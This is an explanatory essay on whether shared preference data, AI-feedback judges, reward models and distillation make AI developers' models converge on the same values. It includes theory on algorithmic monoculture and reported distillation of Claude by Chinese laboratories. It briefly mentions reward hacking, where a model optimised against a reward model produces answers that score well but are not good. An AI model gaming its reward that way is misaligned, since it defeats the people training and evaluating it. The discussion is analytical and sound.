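# Shared Preference Data, AI Feedback and the Convergence of Values across AI Developers

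## How developers train values into language models

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train a model on huge collections of text, then train it further on how to answer people. In this later training, a person or another AI system has to decide which answers are better, and many of these decisions depend on values as much as on facts. Developers often reuse one another's work here, including published collections of judgements, models that score answers, and text written by a competitor's model. This raises the question of whether models from different developers end up with the same values, and whether the field is settling on those values before anyone has properly tried the alternatives.

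*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's values as the positions that underlie its answers to questions calling for a normative judgement and not just for facts. It measures them by sampling several answers to each of many questions on a topic and recording how often the answers are supportive, opposed or neutral. In this sense, a model has a value if its answers lean one way with some regularity, whether or not it has an inner life.

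Suppose a user has a secure but dull job and asks whether to quit and start a business. Answer 1 encourages them to quit because their savings will last a year and they may regret never trying. Answer 2 advises them to stay because their family depends on the salary and they could test the idea at weekends first. Both answers are sensible and free of factual errors, but answer 1 gives more weight to freedom and achievement, while answer 2 gives more weight to security and family duty.

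### From predicting text to answering questions

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A base model from Meta's Llama family supplied the name, then continued with other officeholders, an executive order and facts about the calendar. A model with further training gave only the name and the dates of the two terms.

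A base model that receives the job question might well continue with more posts from an imaginary careers forum, but it also assigns some probability to answer 1 and some to answer 2. Those probabilities depend on the pretraining text, so they can differ between two base models before anyone has tried to teach the models values.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the base model to reproduce those answers, using the same next-token method as before. If the example answers to career questions mostly advise caution, the model will tend to advise caution too. Bhatia and colleagues found that this step did most to set their models' stances, and that standard preference data changed those stances little afterwards.

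Supervised fine-tuning is also the first stage after pretraining where one developer's values can reach another's model, because one developer's model can write the example answers used to train another's. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the standard recipe in 2022, used about 10,000 examples, mainly written by humans. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million, mostly synthetic and drawn from several other developers' models.

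The third step, preference training, uses comparisons between a better answer and a worse one, whereas fine-tuning gives the model one answer to imitate. It works partly because people and models find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Developers now repeat and interleave these steps, and they add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and code. The question of whether to quit a job has no checkable solution, so this reinforcement learning affects the model's answer to it only indirectly.

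### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two candidate answers and a record of which one the judge chose. Some interfaces also let annotators say how strongly they prefer an answer. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale but reduced each rating to a plain choice before training. "Chosen" only means better than the other answer shown, so both answers may be good or both may be bad.

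The record also omits the annotator's reason for the choice. An annotator may pick answer 1 because they value independence or because they like its friendlier tone, and the dataset entry is the same in both cases. A developer who downloads someone else's preference dataset inherits thousands of such choices, along with any leanings in the original annotators and their instructions.

The usual way to turn pairs into a training signal is to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The link between scores and choices comes from a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer 1 has score r1 and answer 2 has score r2, then

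P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(r2 − r1))

Say the reward model gives answer 1 a score of 2 and answer 2 a score of 1. The probability that a judge prefers answer 1 is then 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result, since only the difference counts. Equal scores give 50%.

Training works backwards from observed choices to scores. For each pair, it imposes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's actual choice. With the scores above, the penalty is about 0.31 if the annotator chose answer 1 and about 1.31 if they chose answer 2. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the total penalty over many pairs, so the gap between two scores reflects how unevenly annotators were split. The best-fitting gap is about 1 if 73% of annotators choose answer 1 and about 3 if 95% do. Because each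 answer gets only one score, the scores contain no information about who disagreed or why.

A reward model is a language model with a small added layer that outputs a score instead of text. Developers can share reward models as well as preference data, and anyone can use a published one to score their own model's answers. A reward model also keeps some of the biases of the base model it was built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models trained on identical preference data but built from different base models scored value-laden words differently.

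### How the scores change the model

In the classic version of preference training, the model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so optimising hard against it can produce answers that score well but are not good. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), an overview of the field, lists this "reward hacking" among the method's documented failures. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) from the training objective, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those it started with.

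This objective has an exact solution. Christian and colleagues write it as

trained probability of an answer ∝ base probability of the answer × exp(β × reward)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β (beta) sets how strongly the reward counts against staying close to the starting point. Lambert derives the same result with β defined the other way up, as a divisor of the reward. The derivation rewrites the objective as a distance between the trained model and the reweighted base model, and that distance is smallest when the two coincide. Actual training only approximates the solution. Note too that the "base" in this formula is whatever model enters preference training, which in practice has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning already.

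The formula shows what a shared reward model would and would not do. Suppose three developers all use the reward model above, with its scores of 2 and 1, but start from different models. For simplicity, suppose also that answers 1 and 2 are the only possible ones.

| Starting probability of answer 1 | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40.5% | 83.4% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 95.3% |
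| 80% | 91.6% | 98.8% |

All three models move towards answer 1. With β at 1, the first model still recommends staying in the job more often than not, even though the reward model scores quitting higher. The gap between the first and third models shrinks from 60 percentage points to about 51 with β at 1, and to about 15 with β at 3. The outcome depends on both the base model and the reward, so a shared reward model makes different models alike only to the extent that, in training, the reward outweighs the differences between their base models.

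Preference optimisation also cannot make a model give an answer that the starting model would never produce, because multiplying a probability of zero by any reward still gives zero. In practice, it often acts mainly by reweighting behaviour that is already available, according to *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey of training methods.

The middle row of the table shows how training can exaggerate a majority preference. With an evenly balanced starting model and β at 1, the trained model gives answer 1 about as often as annotators preferred it. With β at 3, it gives answer 1 95% of the time, so the minority view nearly disappears. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed similar exaggeration in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They trained three open base models on survey answers that mixed two groups' opinions in controlled proportions. On the questions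 covered in training, the models leaned further towards the majority group than the data did. This also happened after supervised fine-tuning alone, so the reward formula cannot be the whole explanation. The exaggeration largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method from 2023, rearranges the formula so that an answer's reward measures how far training has raised its probability above what the starting model gave it. The developer puts this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry model and trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Values from outside can still enter through the pairs.

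### When another model supplies the judgement

AI feedback replaces the human judge with a strong language model, which receives the prompt and both answers and picks one, often with a written list of principles to apply. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the cost of a model's judgement at less than a cent.

The method goes back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model first criticised and revised its own answers using written principles, and the revised answers became fine-tuning data. A model then compared pairs of answers under one of the principles, and its choices became preference data. These choices depend heavily on how the principle is worded. In the job example, a model told to "choose the answer that best respects the user's independence" will probably pick answer 1, while one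 told to "choose the answer less likely to lead to serious hardship" will probably pick answer 2.

AI feedback can therefore carry values between developers at the preference step. If a developer uses another company's model to pick the winning answers, that model's leanings enter the data, even when the developer writes its own prompts and its own model produces every candidate answer. Lambert's rule of thumb, which is a practitioner's summary rather than a measurement, is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, whereas AI preference data has little noise and a lot of bias. This fits the concern about shared judges, because a thousand annotators will disagree about the job question, while one model asked a thousand times will mostly give the same answer. It is unclear how far this applies to the leading developers, since they still treat human preference data as a competitive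 advantage and do not publish their mix of human and AI feedback.

Distillation is more direct. A teacher model, usually a stronger one, writes answers, and the developer trains a student model to reproduce them. This normally happens during fine-tuning and requires only the teacher's text. If the teacher nearly always tells people to keep their job until they have a year's savings, the student will learn to give the same advice, along with learning the teacher's grammar and arithmetic. The training text may not even need to include requests for advice. Liu and colleagues report that value preferences passed to students through texts with no explicit opinion questions.

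In closer forms of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. These forms are harder to use on a competitor's model because they need access to those probabilities and often require both models to divide text into tokens in the same way. Some developers use them to merge their own specialist models into one. Kimi K3, a recent Chinese model, had nine such teachers. This merging does not by itself bring in anything from another developer.

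Finally, a developer can write a specification, or constitution, that states how its models should behave and what they should value. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The framework covers matters such as following instructions, resolving conflicts between them and respecting users' freedom. Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, which the company treats as the final authority on Claude's intended character.

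A specification affects a model only when someone uses it in training or gives it to the model as instructions. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, considers training the more important use, specifically creating and grading training data. Joe Carlsmith helped write Claude's constitution, but the talk gives a personal view rather than Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes a similar process, in which Claude uses the constitution to produce synthetic training data, including rankings of possible responses. A specification can therefore shape both fine-tuning, through example answers written to fit it, and the preference step, through the principles a judge applies.

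A second developer can do the same with the same text. Anthropic has released its constitution for anyone to use without permission, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* invites developers and researchers to adapt and build on the Model Spec. But copying a specification is a weaker form of sharing than copying data, because each developer still has to turn the text into examples and judgements. Outsiders mostly cannot see how much effort goes into that. Lambert points out that two organisations with similar goals can get very different results if one works hard to follow a mediocre specification and the other makes little effort to follow an excellent one.

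## What a value monoculture is, and why it might be harmful

A value monoculture is a state in which models from different developers rank values alike and share the same errors because their developers built them from common sources. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one pest can destroy every field planted with the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses it to mean many decision-makers relying on a single algorithm. AI developers do not quite fit this definition, since each trains its own models. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends the term to systems built in similar ways, such as from the same training data, a sense that fits AI developers better.

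Similarity between models is therefore a value monoculture only if it extends across developers, concerns values, and comes from sources the developers share.

### What it is easily confused with

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) describes models whose output is much narrower than their training data, such as models that write only positive reviews of books that divided readers. This differs from a value monoculture, in which models from different developers have similar values. If one developer's model always tells people to quit a dull job and another's always tells them to stay, each model is repetitive, but together they still offer two opinions. The two problems are commonly confused, partly because, as *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues) points out, methods for measuring diversity have rarely gone beyond sampling one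 model repeatedly.

Models can also share a style. Two assistants may both write in bullet points and a soothing tone but disagree about whether a user should quit their job. Preference data does not separate style from values. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models pick up the value behind a set of choices or a superficial preference that happens to accompany it, and models mostly picked up the superficial preference. If the same holds when developers train on preference data, a shared dataset might spread a writing style more readily than a ranking of values.

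Models can also agree because each found a good answer on its own. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) subtract this expected agreement before they call two models similar, and they look mainly at overlapping mistakes. Their method needs an answer key, which most questions about values lack, so the only way to tell a monoculture from a sound consensus is to look at how the agreement came about.

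Finally, one model may serve many people's values badly. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) addresses this problem and presents evidence that standard training may narrow the range of views a model reflects. The problem could arise even if only one developer existed. Conversely, ten developers with ten rigid but different models would not form a value monoculture, though each model would suit some users poorly. Those users could at least switch to another model, which would not help them in a monoculture.

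### Two test cases

A useful test for a value monoculture is whether models would still agree if each developer had used its own sources. Suppose that every major model condemns torture. This agreement is not a value monoculture, even if the developers shared a dataset that condemns torture, because separate groups of annotators with separate instructions would very probably condemn it too.

Suppose that every model ranks autonomy above family duty because the annotators of one widely reused dataset did. Other annotators could easily have ranked the two the other way round, so the models' agreement depends on who happened to label the data. Someone who asks three assistants about leaving a secure job seems to get three independent opinions, but all three reflect the preferences of the same group of annotators.

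Something like the second case may exist. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compares 21 language models with 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. People differed a good deal in the values they preferred in answers, even within one country, while all 21 models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values rather than traditional and survival values. The comparison shows that the models are similar but does not trace the similarity to any dataset, so it cannot settle whether the second case exists.

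The models would all rank autonomy first whether or not that ranking was correct, so the agreement of ten models would be no better evidence for it than the dataset was. If the original annotators were wrong, every model would be wrong too. A convinced individualist might object that the ranking is correct, so there is no error to share, but the models' agreement wouldn't help show that.

The test depends on which replacement sources one imagines. Text from a century that accepted judicial torture might end the first agreement too, so the sensible comparison is with sources developers could realistically use today, such as annotators from other countries or a different judge model. Even so, many real values will fall between the two cases.

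### How a better shared algorithm can leave everyone worse off

Sharing can be harmful even when the shared source is better than what each developer could make alone. Kleinberg and Raghavan show this with a simple model of hiring.

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate is worth the same to either firm, but neither firm can observe that worth directly. Each firm chooses between its own human evaluator and an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but firms that use it get the same ranking, whereas the human evaluators err independently. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the available candidate it ranks highest.

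If two firms share a hiring algorithm, the firm that hires first loses nothing, but the second has to take the algorithm's second choice. With its own evaluator, the second firm would get that evaluator's first choice unless the first firm had already hired that person. Under several standard assumptions about ranking errors, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is worth more on average than the second candidate. The second firm therefore does better with an independent ranking if it is as accurate as the algorithm's.

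Now let the algorithm slowly improve. At some point its extra accuracy exactly makes up for the lost independence, and a firm whose rival uses the algorithm no longer cares which method it uses itself. The combined value of the two hires at that point is as follows:

- **Both use the algorithm:** the value of hiring first with a human evaluator, plus the value of hiring second with a human evaluator after a rival who used the algorithm. (The firm's indifference makes this substitution possible.)
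- **Both use human evaluators:** the value of hiring first with a human evaluator, plus the value of hiring second with a human evaluator after a rival who also used one.

The second total is larger, because a less accurate rival is more likely to leave a good candidate behind. If the algorithm then improves slightly, each firm does better by adopting it whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow all traffic.

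The loss is often small. In one of their examples, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets an average value of about 0.551 when all use the algorithm and 0.552 when none does. In another, the loss is about 4%. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the humans, sharing it is better, and under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves for a more general version that when every firm makes its best choice given what the others do, the total value is at least half of the best achievable, for any number of firms. The proof assumes that each ranking is more likely than not to put the better of any two candidates first. The guarantee weakens as the sources become systematically biased, which is the case that matters most for values.

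AI developers have the same incentive as the firms in the hiring result. Each developer benefits from using the best available preference data or judge model, and has little reason to take into account the loss of an independent judgement. The result itself does not carry over directly, because only one firm can hire a given candidate, whereas any number of developers can put autonomy first.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a shared hiring algorithm need not leave more people jobless, because the number of jobs stays the same. Exclusive hiring also protects firms by forcing some experimentation, since they cannot all hire the favourite and some have to try other people. Developers lack this protection, because nothing similar pushes a second developer to try the second-best ranking of values.

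Hedden and Raghavan argue that perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture is that it leads to too little exploration. In their model, people arrive one after another and choose whichever of two options has the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, an unlucky early run can permanently stop people from choosing the better option. When several groups keep separate records, they all abandon the better option only if each group has its own unlucky run. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely to produce the evidence that identifies the better option. Philosophers of science study a related idea, transient diversity, in which members of a community pursue different options for a while before they agree.

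They also give a serious argument for monoculture. A single algorithm that pools the information of several independent ones can do as well as the separate algorithms, and often better. For values, this might mean averaging the verdicts of several judge models, which would help only if the judges' errors were reasonably independent. Deliberate experiments or a few users who ignore the recommendations can also restore much of the missing exploration.

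### Measuring failures that every system shares

Kleinberg and Raghavan count the cost to the firms. Bommasani and colleagues look at the people the systems judge, and in particular at anyone whom every system fails. Some such cases will occur by chance, and inaccurate systems will produce more of them, so the measure is a ratio:

outcome homogenisation = observed rate at which all systems fail the same person ÷ product of the systems' separate failure rates

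If three systems each fail 10% of people and their failures are independent, all three fail the same person in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or 0.1%, and the ratio is 1. If the systems are identical, all three fail the same 10%, which is 100 times as many people, so the ratio is 100. The maximum ratio rises as systems improve. Three identical systems that each fail only 1% of people have a ratio of 10,000, so comparisons make most sense between groups of systems with similar failure rates.

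Unrelated systems can produce a high ratio if some cases are harder than others. Suppose that 20% of cases are hard, and that three unrelated systems each fail a random half of the hard cases and none of the easy ones. Each system then fails 10% of all cases. If every case were equally hard, all three would fail together on 0.1% of them. Instead, they fail together on an eighth of the hard cases, which is 2.5% of the total, so the ratio is 25. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found this problem in real data. When they allowed questions to differ in difficulty, much of the apparent excess agreement between language models disappeared. They also warn that a blind spot shared by a set of very similar models looks just like a hard question, so adjusting for difficulty can hide real excess agreement.

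Controlled experiments avoid much of this difficulty because researchers can directly vary what the systems share. Bommasani and colleagues tested what they call the component-sharing hypothesis, that systems with shared components will fail the same people more often. They first used loan and census records to train small models on related tasks, such as predicting whether someone has a job and whether they have health insurance. They trained the models either all on the same records or each on a separate set of the same size from the same population.

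Models that shared records generally failed the same people more often than models that did not. Each model's error rate was almost the same in both cases, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference. There were exceptions, and the gap closed as the datasets grew. In the census data, the effect was much clearer for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compares groups could miss it.

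Sharing a pretrained model gave mixed results. For images, Bommasani and colleagues built classifiers that detected earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some were built on CLIP, a large pretrained image model, and others were trained from scratch. The classifiers trained from scratch had the most failures in common, although the hypothesis implied they would have the fewest. The researchers suspect that these classifiers picked up quirks of the small celebrity dataset, and that CLIP's broader training helped the others avoid them.

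The text classifiers all started from the language model RoBERTa, and their failures were most alike when developers left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a small layer on top. Retraining all of RoBERTa's parameters made the failures less alike, but so did a method that left 99.92% of the parameters unchanged. The amount that models share is evidently a poor guide to how alike their results will be. A list of the datasets and base models that AI developers have in common is therefore not enough to show that a value monoculture exists.

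One way a shared data source can lead to shared errors is by leaving people out. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses a rare group that may be missing from the training sample, so that every model trained on that sample can fail the group. If the group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample of 100 people has about a 37% chance of containing none of its members. Three developers using the same sample would therefore have about a 37% chance of all missing the group, compared with about 5% if each drew its own sample. Preference datasets are far larger than 100 entries, but they can come from a narrow pool of annotators, and collecting more judgements from the same pool would not add the missing people.

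### The worry as five premises

The worry about AI developers can be set out as an argument. Each premise needs a different kind of evidence.

1. **Developers share sources.** The evidence is mostly documentary: technical reports, dataset descriptions and licences. Where developers keep their methods secret, researchers have to look for traces of one model in another's output.
2. **Their models' values are alike.** Researchers can test this by putting the same value-laden questions to models from different developers. They also need a baseline, such as the variety of answers that people give.
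3. **The sharing causes the likeness.** This calls for training experiments that change the shared component and keep everything else fixed. Comparisons between finished commercial models are weaker evidence, because those models have so much in common.
4. **Agreement has come before the alternatives were tested.** The relevant evidence is historical, namely which other values or methods developers have tried and how seriously. Mathematical models of research communities can help to show when stopping early does damage.
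5. **The agreement is hard to undo.** Retraining experiments can measure how much new data it takes to shift a model's values. The cost of collecting that data, and developers' willingness to pay it, matter as well.

The first three premises together amount to the claim that a value monoculture exists. The fourth and fifth add that this monoculture is premature and likely to last. The second could be true without the third if, for example, the models agree because each reached a sensible view.

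The reward models that Christian and colleagues trained on identical preference data favoured words related to agency if built on Llama, and words related to communion if built on Google's Gemma. This counts against the third premise as far as shared preference data is concerned. But the difference was surprisingly durable when they varied the source and amount of that data, which suggests that values acquired in pretraining are hard to train away. If developers' models are alike because of their pretraining sources, this durability would support the fifth premise.

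## What developers share with one another

The first premise, that developers share sources, is easiest to check for open developers, who publish their training recipes and often their data. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish much less. Most of what outsiders know about copying from their models comes from accusations and from papers by researchers who openly trained on the models' answers.

### Open preference datasets

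The table covers nine well-known open collections. Two are the mixtures that Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, made for its Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 models. Qwen is Alibaba's family of models, and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

| Dataset | Size | Who wrote the answers | Who judged them | Where it went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic, 2022) | About 170,000 pairs | Anthropic's own models | Crowdworkers | Early open reward models; the first DPO experiments |
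| UltraFeedback (Tsinghua University and others, 2023) | About 64,000 prompts with four answers each | 17 models from several developers | GPT-4 | Hugging Face's Zephyr; Ai2's Tülu 2 |
| HelpSteer2 (NVIDIA, 2024) | About 10,000 pairs | Mostly NVIDIA's own models | Paid annotators | NVIDIA's Nemotron reward models |
| Unified Feedback (2024) | Several hundred thousand pairs | Many models, through older datasets | People and GPT-4 | Open reward models |
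| PRISM (2024) | About 8,000 conversations | 21 models from several developers | 1,500 people from 75 countries | Mainly research |
| Skywork v0.2 (Skywork, 2024) | About 77,000 pairs | Mostly Meta's Llama models | Mostly another reward model; people for some pairs | Skywork's own reward models |
| Tülu 3 mixture (Ai2, 2024) | About 270,000 pairs for the smaller model | Tülu 3 itself and other developers' models | GPT-4o | Tülu 3 |
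| OLMo 3 mixtures (Ai2, 2025) | About 150,000 to 260,000 pairs, depending on the model | Mostly two Qwen models | Mostly nobody; GPT-4.1 for some pairs | OLMo 3 |
| Community Alignment (Meta, 2025) | 233,319 comparisons | Language models prompted to give varied answers | People in five countries | Open to any developer; uptake unclear |

People made all the judgements in HH-RLHF, HelpSteer2, PRISM and Community Alignment. In the other five datasets, at least some of the judgements come from OpenAI's models, either directly or through older data. This gives OpenAI a lot of influence, even though it released none of the nine datasets.

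GPT-4's preferences reached the Skywork data by the least obvious route. GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback. Researchers used those scores, along with other data, to train a reward model called ArmoRM. Another group used ArmoRM to rank answers by Llama models and published the results in a collection called Magpie. Skywork, a Chinese developer, took most of its pairs from Magpie. A company that trains on the Skywork data therefore gets some of GPT-4's preferences, heavily diluted, even if it has never used an OpenAI model.

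Later mixtures reuse different parts of earlier ones. Unified Feedback merges existing datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and keeps their original prompts, answers and judgements. Skywork's set does the same with part of HelpSteer2. Tülu 3 reuses prompts from UltraFeedback but has new answers and judgements. Prompts determine which questions come up in training, but this affects values less than the choice of judge does. Tülu 3's judge, however, was a later model from the same company as UltraFeedback's.

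OLMo 3 is different because most of its preference pairs needed no judge. For each prompt, Ai2 collected one answer from a large Qwen model and one from a very small Qwen model, and counted the large model's answer as better. Preference training mostly responds to differences between the two answers, so these pairs may pass on less of the Qwen developer's values than their source suggests. If both models tell a user to keep a dull but secure job, the new model learns little from the pair about whether to give that advice. It learns most from the ways the large model's answers differ from the small one's, and much of that difference is probably competence.

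The judges' instructions also limit how much information about values these datasets contain. UltraFeedback had GPT-4 score answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed instructions. None of these criteria covers whether freedom matters more than security. A judge's leanings can still affect which advice about a job it scores as more helpful, but a large share of the prompts in such collections are requests for facts, text or code, where those leanings matter little. HH-RLHF is more directly about values, since part of it records which of two answers crowdworkers found less harmful.

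Errors spread through shared data. In UltraFeedback's first release, a processing fault gave some very poor answers a top overall score. Hugging Face trained Zephyr on a version with this fault before Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, noticed it and published a corrected version. The fault was noticeable because the answers with top scores were plainly bad. A consistent leaning towards autonomy in GPT-4's judgements would be much harder to notice, because each answer it favoured would look reasonable.

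Meta's researchers built Community Alignment partly to counter this sort of narrowness. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* argues that existing collection methods miss much of the variety in human preferences because the candidate answers are too alike. By that argument, replacing an AI judge with a thousand people would not be enough if they could only choose between two versions of the same advice.

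### Open reward models

Developers can use a published reward model's scores in reinforcement learning. They can also use them to choose which answers to train on, as Magpie did with ArmoRM.

Many open reward models also share a base model. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading open reward models, all built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. According to earlier work they cite, the choice between the two accounted for about 27% of the variation in how much the reward models' word rankings differed.

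One of Skywork's reward models combines the work of several companies. It started from Google's Gemma, and its training data included ratings that NVIDIA had paid for and answers from Meta's Llama models, most of them ranked by a reward model that had learned partly from OpenAI's GPT-4. If five developers used Skywork's model, they would all be relying on the same mix of sources. Whether that mix makes the model less biased depends on whether the sources have different biases.

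This evidence shows that the components are available and that open developers use them. It is much weaker evidence about commercial products, because a company can download a dataset for an experiment and never use it in anything it sells, and most companies do not say which datasets they used.

### Distillation from closed models

The largest public accusations that one developer had distilled another's models began in February with Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The report attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. A follow-up in September, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), named seven laboratories. The figures below are Anthropic's, and each is a minimum.

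| Laboratory | February report | September report | Main material | Claude as judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days | Reasoning; some grading and political rewriting | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | Reasoning, coding, tool use, data analysis | Not mentioned |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | Coding and tool use | Not mentioned |
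| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | Not mentioned |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days | Reasoning, mainly cleaning up harvested transcripts | Yes |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days | User conversations and coding sessions | Yes |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure | Recorded user exchanges with Claude | Not mentioned |

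The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than ten times the February total. The individual figures cover different lengths of time, so they are a poor guide to which laboratory relied on Claude most. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think tank report from October, uses an earlier figure of 28.8 million for Alibaba. That figure covers late April to early June and overlaps with the later one, so the two cannot be added together.

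Anthropic says the material was overwhelmingly about coding, reasoning and using software tools. A laboratory that wants a better programming assistant has little reason to pay for Claude's opinions on subjects such as family duty. Some of the material did cover other subjects, and it matters more for values than its small share suggests.

Grading is the clearest example of one developer's model providing feedback for another's. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to score answers against a rubric (a list of marking criteria), so that Claude acted as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Zhipu later used Claude to judge model outputs and to score and filter training data, and Xiaomi used it to judge the quality of some answers. In a separate project on cybersecurity problems, Zhipu had Claude grade answers written by another American company's model, so two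 American developers' models helped shape a Chinese one.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter article, describes DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, only about 1% of the February total, as quite small. That seems fair for teaching a model to reason or write code, but preference datasets are small too. The Skywork set has about half as many pairs, and HelpSteer2 has about 10,000. Anthropic has not said how many of the 150,000 exchanges were grading or what the rubrics covered. If even a fifth were grading and the rubrics dealt with advice as well as correctness, there would be enough data to shape a reward model. If the rubrics were about code, we could learn very little about values from them. DeepSeek presumably also wrote the rubrics, in which case the standards were partly its own.

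In its other unusual use of Claude, DeepSeek asked for "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders. Anthropic thinks the aim was probably to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics. If so, training on this text would make DeepSeek's models less like Claude on those subjects, even though Claude wrote it, because DeepSeek chose the policy it followed.

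One developer's values can also reach another's models through ordinary conversations. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed conversations between their own models and users into Claude, then trained on Claude's replies. Many of these sessions involved coding, but users also ask for advice, and nobody outside the companies knows how often they asked for it in these sessions.

According to the same report, Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented its replies as their own models' work. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. A person who asked Claude about leaving a secure job and then asked Kimi, Moonshot's model, for a second opinion could have received both answers from Claude. A researcher comparing the models through an affected service could likewise have been comparing Claude with itself, and the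 resulting similarity would not have come from shared training.

Both Anthropic and the US government say that distilled models can lose the original's safeguards. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said this of guardrails meant to keep outputs "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". If they are right, distillation passes on a model's skills more readily than its safeguards. This is plausible for refusals, because a laboratory collecting millions of coding answers will collect very few examples of Claude refusing a request. It is less clear for subtler value preferences, since Liu and colleagues found that a student model can pick these up from texts that contain no opinion questions.

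### What Chinese documents show

A provider can see what people asked its model but usually has to infer how they used the answers. Papers by the people who trained on those answers are better evidence of how they were used. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. Reuters found that distillation from American models had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use.

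In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train a Qwen model further. In April 2025, researchers at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, described having GPT-4 and GPT-4o write non-Chinese training material, which they refined, scored and used to train smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described training a small model on GPT-4o's plans for coordinating AI agents on programming problems.

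The first and third of these are about problem-solving. Alibaba's multilingual material is the most likely to carry values, because a model trained on it might learn much of its way of answering everyday questions in, say, Spanish from GPT-4. Reuters does not describe the questions, so this is only a possibility.

The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work on capabilities and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. The same could happen with values, perhaps more easily, because a developer's test scores will show that it has fallen behind on mathematics but not that it has copied a leaning towards autonomy.

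### The replies and the American response

The accused companies have said little. Alibaba, Meituan and the university did not respond to Reuters. Alibaba also did not respond in June, when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times asked about an earlier accusation (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

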